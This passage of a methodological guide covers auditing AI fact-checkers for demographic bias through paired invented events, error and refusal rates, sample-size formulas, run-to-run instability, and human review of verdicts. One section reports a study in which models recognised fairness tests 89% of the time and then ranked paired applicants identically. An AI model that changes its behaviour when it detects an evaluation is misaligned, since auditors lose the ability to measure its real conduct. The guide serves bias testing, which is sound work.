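The three ratios are estimates. If each were half as large, the probability would be just under 95%, so the checker should say that the verdict depends partly on judgement.

A language model can fill in much of this form. It should estimate plausibility and assess the source in separate conversations, as with source ratings, and a short program should do the arithmetic. Any prior the model supplies without a source should be marked as a guess on the form.

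### Building an audit from invented events

Real claims make poor test material because changing a person's nationality usually makes a true claim false, and the model may have more information about one country than another. Invented events avoid both problems, since the auditor decides what happened and writes the documents.

In one event, a councillor in the invented town of Lindmoor gives a road contract to her brother's company. One version describes her as born in Norway and the other as born in Nigeria, and nothing else changes. The system under test checks each version in three conditions:

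1. **Claim alone.** The right verdict is "not established", since the model can't know anything about Lindmoor.
2. **Claim with a named source.** A council clerk reports having seen the contract. The clerk's word may not settle the matter, but it should count equally in both versions. A further set of pairs changes the clerk's birthplace and keeps the councillor's the same.
3. **Claim with decisive documents.** The model gets the signed contract and the company's ownership record, which establish the claim. For a false claim, the documents show that a stranger owns the company.

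A model might answer "not established" to every claim in the first condition and still have different priors for the two groups. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested models that return a probability for each possible answer. One commercial model chose "unknown" for 99.5% of ambiguous questions about people, but the probability it gave to the other answers leaned towards stereotypes. The auditor should therefore record a probability as well as a verdict.

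The events should include achievements as well as accusations. Rejecting a true accusation against a Nigerian-born councillor helps her, while rejecting her true account of winning an engineering prize harms her. Combining the two kinds of error could make opposite biases cancel out.

| Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Gap with the claim alone, but not with documents | The model has different priors for the groups, and good evidence corrects them. Claims without documents are at risk |
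| Gap when the clerk's birthplace changes | The model gives one group's testimony less weight |
| Gap that remains with decisive documents | The group affects the verdict even when the evidence settles it. This is the most serious result |
| Gap only with documents | The model may be misreading one version, perhaps because of an unfamiliar name |
| Many errors for both groups with documents | The model isn't using the evidence properly, which needs fixing first |
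| No gap | The audit found no difference large enough for it to detect |

### Counting errors and refusals

The auditor needs three rates for each group. The false rejection rate is the share of true claims that the model rejects, counting "not established" as a rejection when the documents settle the matter. The false acceptance rate is the share of false claims that the model labels supported. Without false claims in the test, a model that approved everything would get a perfect score. The refusal rate is the share of all claims for which the model gives no verdict.

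Refusals have to stay in the totals. Suppose a model checks 100 true claims about each group, with decisive documents:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 85 | 63 |
| Falsely rejected | 10 | 7 |
| Refused | 5 | 30 |
| False rejections as a share of verdicts | 10.5% | 10% |

An auditor who excludes the refusals from the analysis will report that the model treats the groups almost identically, although it confirmed 22 fewer true claims about group B.

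### How many pairs an audit needs

For each pair with a true claim, the model can accept both versions, reject both, or reject either one alone. Pairs in which it treats both versions the same don't show which group it favours, so the test compares how often it rejects only one group's version with how often it rejects only the other's.

Suppose the auditor expects 8% of pairs to flip against one group and 3% to flip against the other. The false rejection rates then differ by 5 percentage points. Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a manual page for statistical software, gives a formula for the number of pairs. With a and b as the two flip rates, it is approximately:

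pairs = ((1.96 × √(a + b) + 0.84 × √(a + b − (a − b)²)) / (a − b))²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so an audit of an unbiased model has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists. For a = 0.08 and b = 0.03, the answer is about 343 pairs.

With that many pairs, the auditor would expect about 27 flips against one group and 10 against the other. McNemar's test divides the difference by the square root of the total, which gives 17/√37, or 2.8. Anything above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

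Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) recommend the exact version of McNemar's test in *Instability Floors*. But *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the exact version needs considerably more pairs than the ordinary version or a variant called mid-p, so mid-p seems a better choice when few pairs flip.

An auditor who can't make pairs, for example because the claims are real, has to compare separate samples. UCLA's *Two independent proportions power analysis* describes how to plan this with standard software. A common approximation for false rejection rates of 10% and 15% is:

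items per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05²

This comes to about 680 verdicts per group, or 1,360 in total. The paired test needs 686 verdicts to detect the same 5-point gap, because each event serves as its own comparison.

The 343 pairs cover only one comparison. True accusations, false accusations, true achievements and false achievements each need their own set, which makes 1,372 events. With two versions and three conditions, the model has to give 8,232 verdicts, before any repeats or the extra pairs for the clerk. A program can collect that many verdicts, but the events are a lot of material to write. A language model could draft them, but a person should check that the documents settle each claim.

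An auditor who makes ten independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. It is best to choose the main comparison in advance and apply a stricter standard to the others.

### When the model disagrees with itself

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a clinical AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients, without changing anything. The agent's decision differed in 8.7% of the comparisons between runs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

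The share of verdicts that flip is therefore a poor measure of bias. Suppose a model rejects a true claim 30% of the time for one group and 40% of the time for the other. Two runs for the first group would disagree 42% of the time, and one run for each group would disagree 46% of the time, so a 10-point bias raises the flip rate by only 4 points. The direction of the flips is more informative. In 28% of the cross-group pairs, the model rejects the claim only for the second group, and in 18% it rejects the claim only for the first. The difference between these shares is the full 10-point bias.

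Random flips also make a gap harder to detect. If noise raised the expected flip rates from 8% and 3% to 13% and 8%, the gap would still be 5 points, but the audit would need about 657 pairs instead of 343.

Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend running every version several times and reporting the disagreement among runs of the same version alongside the flips between versions. Repeated runs make each event's result more precise, but ten runs of 35 events still give only 35 independent pairs.

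Turning off random sampling may not stop a model from disagreeing with itself. It removed all disagreement in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, but a model they used through an online service still disagreed with itself in 2.3% of comparisons. An auditor should also test with the real system's settings. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) found that the same reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

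### Other ways an audit can mislead

Some swaps produce unrealistic cases, so *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency care, left out pregnancy and prostate complaints. Swapping a name can also change more than the group, since a name may suggest class or age. *AgentFairBench* (2026) acknowledges that its Hispanic names didn't isolate the effect of race.

The model may also recognise the test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), five models ranked applicants for jobs, loans and medical care. The models always ranked applications equally when they differed in only one detail, whether that detail was race or a hobby. Asked what such a request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. When the researchers also varied the quality of the applications, the rate fell to 2%. An auditor should therefore show the model each version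 of an event in a separate conversation and mix the versions with ordinary claims.

Testing only one wording is also risky. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared ways of signalling a group, including names, dialect and direct statements. In 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender, testing a single cue gave a different direction from most cues. Answer order can matter even more. In tests by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, swapping two options changed between 0% and 73% of choices, depending on the model. An audit should use several names and phrasings for each group, and vary the order of the verdict labels.

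Leaving out part of the data can create a false gap. Vohra and Ravikiran's initial results seemed to show that rewording the instructions biased the models against Black applicants. But the groups had received different applications in that part of the test, and the effect almost vanished when the researchers compared the same applications for each group. If a model fails to answer one version of a pair, the auditor should check that the remaining versions still match.

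An audit that finds no gap may be too small to detect one. If 19 of 343 pairs flip in each direction, the best estimate of the gap is zero, but a gap of up to about 3.5 percentage points in either direction remains plausible. Young and Matthews handle this well, reporting that their models' pain ratings differed between patient groups by less than one point out of ten, but that their first study couldn't exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

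An auditor can also test the audit by planting a bias and trying to detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran added a disparity of 0.50 to their rankings and recovered 0.48, but they couldn't reliably detect one of 0.10. To run this test on a fact-checking model, the auditor could instruct a copy of the model to doubt one group and run the whole audit on that copy.

### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | When it helps most | Main cost |
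|---|---|---|
| Hiding identity | The group is irrelevant to the claim | The checker may lose information about how the source knows |
| Asking for documents | Records exist and people can get them | People without records wait longer or go unheard |
| Scoring against outcomes | The truth emerges later | It is slow, and biased records teach the wrong lesson |
| Human review | Few claims, serious consequences | It takes time, and reviewers have stereotypes too |

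Hiding identity is easy, but a provenance check often starts with a name. One solution is to replace the name with the relevant facts, such as "eyewitness, no financial interest", while somebody else keeps the name for tracing. This won't hide everything. Young and Matthews cite a study in which models could infer people's identity from the wording of anonymised résumés. An auditor can test the remedy by adding a version that mentions no group, which also shows whether the model was penalising one group or favouring the other.

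Documents reduce the influence of the prior the most, so they are usually the best remedy where they exist. The checker has to ask everyone for the same amount of proof, because demanding more documents from some people due to doubts about their group only moves the bias to an earlier step.

In the urn game, giving models feedback on whether each report had been true nearly removed the racial gap. A newsroom can similarly check its judgments against outcomes by recording later corrections. But it also needs to investigate a random sample of the claims it rejected, or it will rarely discover that it wrongly rejected one.

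Human review is the most flexible remedy but the hardest to scale, so it makes most sense for claims that the model labels "refuted" without decisive documents, plus a random sample of the rest. Ideally, reviewers see the evidence before the model's verdict. There is some evidence on how well people catch a system's mistakes when they see both together.

### What to show the reader

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to review an AI system's verdicts on eight claims. For each claim, participants saw a verdict, a certainty score and, in two of the three groups, a written explanation. On the same page, they could open the two documents behind the verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

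Participants used correct verdicts 73% of the time and wrong ones 36% of the time. They therefore caught most of the errors, but also sent about a quarter of the correct verdicts back for more work. At their pace of roughly 30 minutes for eight claims and a questionnaire, reviewing 1,000 claims would take more than 60 hours.

Participants reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions and the explanation in 52%. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, whereas 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies clicked on links to sources. Putting the evidence on the page probably helped, though the task was also different.

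Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the system successfully. That may be true, but every participant had access, so the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without the documents.

The written explanations had no clear effect on how often people accepted wrong verdicts. People given one were less likely to open all the documents (55% to 57% did, compared with 83% of those without one). However, some participants noticed errors when an explanation didn't match the evidence. An explanation is therefore most useful beside the passage it describes, where a reader can compare the two.

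The certainty score influenced participants, who used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. The researchers had chosen the claims so that both kinds of verdict were wrong equally often, but participants had no way of knowing this. A system should show a certainty score only if its developers have confirmed that the score matches the system's accuracy on similar claims.

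The researchers left out source names to avoid bias from familiar ones, and told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. Many still wanted to know where the evidence came from. Some guessed from the writing, the format or, most often, the presence of statistics. Hiding the sources thus led people to judge provenance from content, and an invented statistic could easily have persuaded them.

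These results suggest putting the key passage first, then one or two sentences on how it bears on the claim, then the source and how it got the information. For the Koleva claim, a reader would first see the dated upload record and the manager's words, then an explanation that both place her work before the company's release. A final line would identify the code website and the former manager, and mention that she wants payment. Nobody has tested this exact layout, so a newsroom that adopts it should run a trial that includes some wrong verdicts and count how many its readers accept.
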